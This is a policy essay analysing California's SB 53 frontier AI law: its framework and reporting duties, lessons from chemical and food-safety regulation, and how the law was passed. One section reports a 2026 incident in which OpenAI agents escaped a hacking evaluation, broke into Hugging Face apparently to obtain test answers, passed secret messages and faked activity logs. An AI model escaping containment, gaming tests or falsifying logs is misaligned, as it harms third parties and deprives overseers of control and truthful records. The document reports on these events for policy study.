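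A company that includes this information in a system card has met the duty, so developers that already publish thorough system cards do not need to prepare a second document. This is probably the clearest example in SB 53 of the law adopting an industry format. It also sets minimum contents for system cards, which had varied widely between companies. But the next paragraph of the section encourages disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices" and expressly does not require them. The Legislature therefore set the reporting duty below best practice, even though it had cited best practice as its reason for acting.

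Deployment means making a model available to third parties, so a company can use a model internally without publishing a transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies to the office. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

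SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Outsiders still cannot see much of what a company does, but the company now takes a legal risk if it exaggerates.

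Companies may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but the act does not require companies to file the unredacted text with the state.

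A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in this tier, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty. The act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that released one model in breach of several parts of its framework would face one penalty or several.

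### A voluntary promise under SB 53

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to deploy a Level 3 model if expert red-teamers could show any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. That promise is a useful test of the duty to comply. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, but suppose a large developer had the same sentence in its framework today, and its red-teamers got substantial help with a biological weapon from a new model shortly before release.

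If the company released the model anyway, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for failure to comply with the framework, without having to show that the release hurt anyone or was unreasonable by any general standard. If the company also claimed in its transparency report that the testers had found nothing, that would be a second violation. When frameworks were voluntary, the company would have broken a promise and perhaps suffered some bad publicity.

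The company could still argue that the risk was not "meaningful", because the testers needed days of work and more skill than most criminals have. SB 53 does not define the word, so a court would have to decide what the company had meant by it. The company could also have classified the model at Level 2, where the promise did not apply, or chosen less capable testers and given them only a week. SB 53 does not restrict these choices, though the company's own framework might restrict some of them.

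A more exact promise would be easier to enforce. The framework might specify that five specialists would each spend 100 hours trying to get the model's help with certain weapons, and that the company would not release the model if any of them succeeded at a listed task. A court could check each part of that promise against the company's records. A rival might instead write that it "may consider" delaying a release after worrying test results, which would cover the required subject but leave the rival almost nothing to comply with.

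Under SB 53, the two companies would have very different legal duties, and the one that had promised more would run the greater legal risk. Legislators meant the law to bring less careful companies up to the standard of the more careful ones, but this difference in risk gives the more careful companies a reason to promise less.

### The alternative in SB 1047

SB 1047 relied much less on what companies wrote about themselves. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of severe harm. In the example above, the state could have asked whether a careful developer would have released the model, whatever the company's framework allowed. A company cannot weaken this duty by editing a document, and the duty can cover dangers that no framework anticipated. However, a developer may not learn what the law required until a court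 decides the case, and a new industry has few earlier cases to use as guidance.

SB 53 keeps only a reference to that duty, in finding (p), where the Legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A finding can help a court interpret a statute, but no clause of the act requires due care or penalizes developers for failing to take it.

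The shutdown rule was more specific. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down fully. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer that publishes its model weights cannot switch off the copies others have downloaded. Supporters could not reply that every leading company already met the requirement, an argument they could later make about safety frameworks.

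SB 1047 also required yearly audits by independent assessors and capped penalties at 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. The think tank describes SB 53 as focused on the deployment stage by comparison, which is broadly right, although its duties on internal use begin earlier.

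### What other industries show about mandatory plans

Regulators in other fields have long required companies to write and follow their own safety plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this approach with two more familiar ones. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets each firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires a firm to study the risks of its own operations, plan how to control them, and, in most cases, carry out the plan.

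They see the strongest case for this approach where the government cannot easily measure results and where firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for a single method to suit them all. Chemical safety is one of their examples. A careless plant may go years without a serious accident, so a clean record is weak evidence that a plant is safe. American regulators therefore require plants that handle dangerous chemicals to analyze what could go wrong, write operating procedures and audit themselves.

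AI fits these conditions fairly well. Catastrophes on the scale that SB 53 defines are too rare to serve as a measure of safety, and methods of building and testing models can become outdated within months. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) therefore argue that management-based rules, which they compare to a leash, will work better for AI than fixed prescriptions. But they also make a point that matters for SB 53. A leash protects other people only while someone holds it, and they expect AI to need human oversight in the same way.

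Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to work out what the government must enforce. Let *C* be the cost of making a plan and *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying it out. The firm does not know *M* until it has made the plan, so at first it can only estimate the expected value, *E(M)*. Without regulation, it makes a plan if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and carries it out if *M* turns out to be positive. The government can add an expected penalty for failing to plan, and another for making a plan but not carrying it out. Four cases follow:

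| | Carrying out the plan benefits the firm | Carrying out the plan costs the firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning seems worthwhile** | No mandate needed | Enforce the plan |
| **Planning does not seem worthwhile** | Require planning | Require planning and enforce the plan |

Frontier developers appear to be mostly in the top right cell. Many wrote frameworks before any law required them to, so planning presumably seemed worthwhile, but Anthropic's decision to relax its RSP suggests that some promises later became burdensome to keep. In that situation, a law that only required companies to publish frameworks would accomplish little, so the important part of SB 53 is its requirement that developers "implement" and "comply with" theirs.

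The penalty then has to be large enough to change a company's decision. Suppose delaying a model would cost a company $20 million, and the state has a 50 percent chance of detecting and proving a breach. The expected penalty for one violation at the maximum of $1 million is $500,000, which alone would not persuade the company to wait. Bad publicity or employees' anger might. A court might also find several violations, but it would take 40 at the maximum penalty for the expected fines to match the cost of the delay.

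The model also explains why a duty to follow the plan can discourage good planning. In one of its examples, a firm believes there is a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it:

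(0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The firm would now prefer not to plan at all. SB 53 removes that option by requiring a framework, but a developer can achieve much the same result by leaving costly measures out or describing them vaguely.

Regulators can limit this problem by approving plans in advance. Coglianese and Lazer report that Canada does so for fish processors, while the United States checks the plans only afterward, apparently because the American regulator lacks the money to approve plans for so many plants. California would have only a handful of frameworks to review, but it would be harder to hire people who could judge whether a capability threshold was sensible. SB 53 provides for neither advance approval nor routine inspection.

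### How well such rules have worked

The best statistical evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce their use or release of such chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants and compared the changes at plants under the new laws with the changes elsewhere. She measured the total quantity of toxic chemicals each plant released, the number of chemicals it reported to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, and its efforts to prevent pollution.

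Plants under the planning laws reduced their total releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* summarizes a related analysis by Bennear, which found that facilities under these laws reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable facilities.

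The result is encouraging for SB 53 because it came partly from laws that were weaker in important respects. Massachusetts, for example, requires plants to make plans but not to follow them, and the state does not publish the plans. Even so, about 80 percent of the facilities in a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. SB 53 makes a developer's framework public and binding. However, Massachusetts requires a state-authorized planner to certify each plan, and California has no similar check on frameworks.

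There are good reasons not to expect the same effect from SB 53. A plant that uses less of a toxic chemical often saves money, so planning may reveal changes that its managers are glad to make. A developer that delays a model or restricts what it can do will more often lose money. Evidence about SB 53's effect is also likely to be weaker. For the toxic-chemical laws, researchers could measure the outcome in pounds at thousands of plants, some under the laws and some not. There are too few frontier developers for such a comparison, and the companies that SB 53 covers cannot easily keep separate practices for California and the rest of the country.

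The plants report their own toxic releases, which weakens the data, and this problem would be worse for AI. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, concludes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. California will likewise depend on developers for most of what it knows about their models.

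Food safety provides evidence on how well companies comply when the law requires them to write and follow their own safety plans. In the late 1990s, the United States began to require food processors to write plans that identified where contamination could occur and set limits for each point, and to keep records. Department of Agriculture inspectors were present at every meat and poultry plant, but when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. At 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was adequate.

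Food seems to have become safer anyway. Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer treat these figures as suggestive, since other things could have contributed, but even badly enforced planning may do some good. The inspectors' experience is more worrying for SB 53, because California has no inspectors at the developers and its officials would have the same difficulty judging a plan.

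Results from other management-based programs are mixed. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal program for metal finishers in which participating firms reduced their environmental impacts, but many of the improvements came before the program began. It would be similarly easy to credit an AI law that took effect in 2026 with a framework that a company had published in 2024. In another study, manufacturers that had adopted environmental management systems to satisfy their customers reported better results than other firms in energy use, recycling and spills, but not in other areas.

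Formal management systems may also matter less than the attitudes of managers. A study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, which Coglianese and Nash also discuss, sorted firms into five types, from "true believers" that voluntarily went beyond the law to laggards that resisted even their basic obligations. The committed firms had better environmental results, but researchers have not been able to separate the effect of a formal management system from that of the commitment that led a firm to adopt it. An experienced consultant at the conference behind their article thought that companies that set up such a system because they wanted to manage themselves well would do better than those that did so under pressure. If this is also true of AI developers, a framework may work well at Anthropic partly because the company chose to write it, and the same document may do less at a company that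 has one only because California requires it.

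## Turning incident reporting into a legal duty

When opponents called the framework duty unworkable, supporters of SB 53 could point to a dozen published frameworks, but they had no similar record to cite for incident reports. In the act's findings, which AGORA reproduces, the Legislature justified incident reporting only on the ground that prompt reports would let officials monitor emerging risks and respond if a model developed capabilities that threatened the public. It did not claim that any developer was already sending such reports. Anthropic praised this part of SB 53 in December 2025, although its own federal proposal had left out such a duty.

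Companies did disclose some incidents voluntarily. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain a model. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others had not, and outsiders could not tell whether those companies had no failures or had not disclosed them. Meta disclosed an incident of its own soon afterward. Voluntary disclosure is weak evidence that a legal duty is workable, because the company chooses which incidents to reveal, when, and in how much detail. Legislators had to define an incident themselves, and their definition causes most of the problems with this part of SB 53.

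### What counts, and how soon a developer must report it

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

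Under the first three, a developer has nothing to report until harm has occurred. If a thief copied the weights of a very dangerous model, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless somebody was hurt.

The harm requirement comes partly from a late concession. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including limiting certain kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". The committee did not specify which kinds, but weight theft and loss of control are now the only ones that count only if they cause death or bodily injury, so the change presumably affected one or both.

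A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to file an ordinary report. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be a police force instead of the Office of Emergency Services. The ordinary report can be brief. The state's form has to cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

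New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines than California's 15 days. New York's final RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The signed Illinois law also allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. CSIS listed Illinois at 15 days, which does not match the signed law. The Illinois deadline runs from when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. That wording leaves a developer less room than California's does to argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished a long investigation. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies between two and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

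Faster deadlines help only if the event counts as an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those in California and New York. The Illinois law as a whole "largely tracks" the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An event that California's definition misses may therefore also escape the 72-hour deadlines in Illinois and New York, which take effect on January 1, 2027.

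### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53's definition faced a serious test in July 2026, about six months after the law took effect. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally prevent hacking switched off. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

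The first kind of incident does not fit this case. The agents broke into another company's systems, and neither KQED nor Mission Local reports that anyone took OpenAI's weights or was injured.

The second kind comes closer because the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers both. The act also counts intangible property, so damage to data could qualify. But no reported casualties or property damage from the break-in come close to the required scale.

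OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but the incident doesn't qualify as the third kind because the loss of control did not kill or injure anyone. If death or injury were not required, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by August 5 at the latest, 15 days after its public statement.

### Whether the deception clause applied

KQED reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Politico also found that the incident fell outside the disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

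KQED gave two reasons: the duty covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason leaves out the fourth kind of incident, which does not require harm. The second reads the exclusion too broadly. The exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. The exclusion applies if a company tests whether a model will lie to its overseers and the model lies, but probably not if a model unexpectedly lies during a hacking test.

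Wiener's office seems to have read the clause much the same way, since its press release on the California State Senate website counts lies that a developer catches during routine testing as incidents. OpenAI could still argue that getting around controls is part of hacking, so its test did elicit the relevant behavior. But as KQED describes the test, OpenAI told the models to hack and did not tell them to leave the test environment.

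There is also evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that METR investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against whoever relies on it for monitoring. The messages are a weaker example, since agents can communicate secretly without saying anything false. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had given the state's view, so he may not have had all of this evidence.

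The remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to judge. Hundreds of agents had escaped, coordinated and attacked an outside company, and a much more destructive cyberattack might require many of the same abilities. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that its released models would have. The incident may therefore be weak evidence of the danger from those models. SB 53 does not specify how large an increase is material, or what level of risk to measure the increase from.

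The press and the state may therefore have reached the right result, but the evaluation exclusion is a poor reason for it. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report, and only a court could settle the matter. In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. It has an obvious reason to prefer the narrower reading, and outsiders who disagree often lack the facts to challenge its decision. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

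A compulsory report might not have added much for this incident. OpenAI went public before the 15 days were up, and a brief report to the state would have been exempt from California's public records law. The public would have seen only anonymized, aggregated information in the yearly summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027.

A duty would matter more for incidents that companies keep to themselves. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, which had not been public before. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident either. Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders may examine. OpenAI limited the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's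 request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Even without answering those questions, the short report under SB 53 would have given officials a reason to ask them.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

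This would fill part of the gap. Because of the word "could", an incident would count even if it caused no injury, and the Hugging Face attack would clearly be covered. But the passages Engadget quotes require companies to monitor their models without explicitly requiring them to tell the state what they find. The proposal also defines a serious incident by its effect on third parties, so a model that escaped its test environment and moved through OpenAI's own network would not count unless its conduct could also compromise another organization's secrets. If legislators adopted the wording unchanged, they would again be setting the legal minimum at what a company had offered.

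SB 53's existing duty to report incidents applies whether or not a model has been released, and the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI nevertheless presented the change as extending the law to models still in training or evaluation. In the Hugging Face case, the main obstacle to applying the duty was that nobody had been physically hurt.

It is only partly accurate to call the request a reversal, as several news reports did. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but its position on SB 53 was less definite. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones, but Diario TI points out that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name. The Next Web reports that the company did not support the bill until after Newsom had signed it.

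Reactions to the proposal were mixed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, found OpenAI's account of its support for the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to many policymakers and OpenAI's confirmation helps. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. He noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before. Hugging Face's chief executive had made a broader demand on August 3, calling for laws that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

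Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because the state could have invoked it in several ways. That month he joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in asking developers to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of AI development, with independent checks. They did not mean the pact to replace legislation. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act.

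### The attorneys general turn to older laws

State attorneys general have acted without a new definition. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records of the attack and similar incidents, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop evaluations of advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but cited no frontier AI law. The 15 states do not include California, New York or Illinois.

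California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. The week before the subpoena, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

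Bonta sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he wants civil penalties and a court order requiring the company to change its practices. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and misleading the public about its precautions. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither account mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53.

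The lawsuit shows that a state can act against a developer without proving that anyone was injured or that an event met the definition of a critical safety incident. If Bonta wins, the order could also change how OpenAI tests its models, which a late incident report would not do. But enforcing general laws of this kind is slow and uncertain. The suit came four months after the attack, and the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. These laws also work mainly once an incident is known. Bonta began his investigation after Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the attack, and an attorney general can't subpoena records of an attack that nobody outside the company has heard of.

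### California's definition since the incident

California does not appear to have amended the definition as of mid-November 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. In September, Newsom signed two other AI safety bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they set up a framework for independent audits and a registry of auditors.

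On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations on expanding the reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations were due on November 16, the day Bonta sued, and could lead to a special session of the Legislature. A week before that deadline, the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

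The yearly review that SB 53 requires may not help, even though Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The review covers only the definitions that decide which models and developers fall under the law, not what counts as a critical safety incident.

### Drafting for near misses

Requiring an injury keeps the number of reports small, and it is usually easy to tell whether somebody was hurt. But the requirement also means that officials learn little from near misses, in which a dangerous failure happens to do limited damage. SB 53 covers near misses only through its fourth kind of incident, where a developer has to judge whether a model was deceptive, what an evaluation was for, and how much more likely a very unlikely catastrophe has become. Reasonable people could disagree on each of those points in the Hugging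 Face case.

A broader definition would produce many more reports. If Bonta's figure is right, OpenAI alone might have had dozens to file, some of them about minor events. Developers worried about penalties might report every odd result, and a small state office could overlook the serious cases. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out the law.

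More reports need not lead to equally many disputes, depending largely on whether the law defines an incident as a risk or an event. A phrase such as "could have caused serious harm" invites argument about what might have happened. It is easier to establish that a model entered another organization's systems without permission, left its test environment, or falsified its logs. The law could require labs to report such events however little damage they did, and set the deadline by severity, as the EU Code does. OpenAI would then have had to report the Hugging Face attack, and any disagreement about catastrophic risk would have affected only the deadline.

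Federal drafters have moved partly in this direction. Three of the four kinds of incident in the FRONTIER Act do not require harm to have occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In 2025, legislators could not have defended such a duty by pointing to what responsible labs already did. They can now point to the record of an incident and a request from the company responsible for it.

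## Answering the charge that a bill is unworkable

Senator Scott Wiener made the same argument for both of his frontier AI bills. In August 2024, he said in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". A year later, his office said nearly the same about SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second, so this argument alone cannot explain why SB 53 became law. Opponents also raised many objections unrelated to whether a company could carry out the duties.

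### The fight over SB 1047

Wiener's claim was true of part of SB 1047. Large developers had promised at the White House and in Seoul to test their models for serious dangers, and the bill required such tests along with a written safety protocol. The bill also referred to the precautions and testing procedures of "developers of comparable models", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But the companies had not volunteered to accept the bill's full shutdown requirement, its liability rules or its checks on cloud customers.

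Business groups focused on these additions. On September 6, 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other organizations asked Newsom for a veto. They said that many of their members had supported the White House commitments and that they would support "something similar" in California the following year. They objected that SB 1047 would make a developer liable for harm from a model that somebody else had built from the developer's model. They compared this to holding an engine's designer responsible for any dangerous car that later contained the engine. They also objected to the requirement that cloud companies collect personal data from prospective customers and predict how they would use the computing power. Wiener could not answer either complaint by pointing to what labs already did.

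OpenAI (2024) said little against the duties themselves. In a letter of August 21, it argued that federal agencies with expertise in weapons and national security should regulate frontier models, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", which asked labs only to do "what they've already committed to doing". OpenAI's letter supported his claim by saying that the federal commitments had reinforced its "existing practices". Wiener was nearly right, but he missed OpenAI's main point, that a state is the wrong body to supervise the tests. A company can consistently argue this while testing its own models for catastrophic risk. Wiener had a better answer to the warning that companies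 would leave, which he called a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Fortune, 2024).

Anthropic had more direct evidence, because it was already running a procedure like the one in the bill. In a July 23 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it had applied its RSP to two major product launches and found the policy "a reasonable burden" for companies able to spend more than $100 million on training a model. But it did not support the bill as written. Its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, yet the company still found many ambiguities during the first launch under it, and it concluded that detailed legal standards would be premature. It wanted each company to decide what its own protocol contained. Before any harm occurred, the state would act only if a company failed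 to publish or carry out a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal.

Legislators made some of the changes. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now halfway between the original and the company's own version. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It considered the burden feasible "for companies like ours" but still worried about state requirements for auditors, court orders before any harm had occurred, and short deadlines for reporting incidents. The letter gave supporters good evidence that a large lab could comply, but Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

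In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) did not claim that companies would be unable to comply. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might be warranted. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of risk, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Anthropic's experience with the RSP did not address any of these objections. The message may not include everything that influenced Newsom, since trade groups and members of California's congressional delegation had pressed him for a veto. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*,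 that he would have welcomed Newsom's input while the bill could still be amended.

### The campaign for SB 53

The claim about existing practice fitted SB 53 much better. An analysis for the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) quotes the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies as writing that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the Assembly's final amendments, and contrasted SB 53's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. By then the bill contained most of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024.

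| Anthropic's main requests, July 2024 | SB 1047, late August 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides what its protocol contains | Yes, but with a duty of reasonable care | Yes |
| No new agency for frontier models | A Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency | No new agency |
| Before any harm, action only over missing or ignored protocols, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | The Attorney General could seek court orders to enforce the whole bill | Penalties for missing documents or reports, false statements and failing to follow the framework |
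| No checks on cloud customers | Checks required | No checks |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Liability if a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe | Yes | No new liability |

Despite the resemblance, Wiener may not have worked from Anthropic's letter, since the governor's expert group also recommended transparency and incident reporting. But SB 53 leaves out the item Anthropic had called the core. In its August letter, the company again suggested stronger liability as one way to give developers a stronger incentive than public disapproval. On liability, SB 53 therefore required less than a leading developer had offered to accept a year earlier.

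Trade groups opposed the bill anyway. In a letter of August 12, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) told Newsom that SB 53 would create an "unworkable compliance regime". Its main reason was the bill's requirement for third-party audits, which had little basis in company practice and which legislators removed before the final vote. The association also objected to the scope of the transparency reports and to a definition of catastrophic risk that it considered vague.

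Chamber of Progress, another trade group, complained of "an impractical level of detailed planning and documentation" for every conceivable misuse. It also feared that published reports would expose business strategies or show attackers where a model was weak. Parts of its statement, which the Senate analysis reproduces, concern an earlier version of the bill. For example, the group objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the final bill used computing power and revenue instead.

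OpenAI cited existing practice to argue against new state duties. On August 11, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, told Newsom that the EU Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" (2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This implied that OpenAI could meet such requirements, but also that a separate state duty would add little except paperwork. Senator Scott Wiener's office had a partial answer: under EU law, companies disclose their plans privately to an agency, while SB 53 makes them publish those plans.

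After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government, and Meta called the law "a positive step" (Fortune, 2025). Neither had championed the bill, and Tech Policy Press points out that trade groups with some of these companies as members had urged a veto. The companies' mild public statements are therefore weak evidence that they accepted the duties, because a trade group can oppose a bill on behalf of members that prefer to stay quiet.

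The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, 2025, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

### Feasibility and cost for large companies

Pointing to existing practice works best against the claim that large developers cannot do what a law requires, because a dozen companies had already published safety frameworks, some while competing at the frontier.

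The answer is weaker on cost, because the same practice is more expensive when the state can penalize mistakes. Anthropic could correct the ambiguities in its RSP without consequence in 2023 and 2024. Under SB 53, an ambiguity might lead to a dispute with the Attorney General, so a company will probably spend more on lawyers and on records of what it did. Experience with the voluntary frameworks doesn't show how large those costs would be.

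Supporters who cite a lab's experience also have to address the experience that counts against their position. Anthropic said in July 2024 that, from its experience deploying models, a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract people responding to an incident than to help them. New York and Illinois later chose that deadline anyway. They may have been right, but a legislature that treated Anthropic as the authority on what is workable would have had to reject the deadline.

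### Objections that existing practice does not answer

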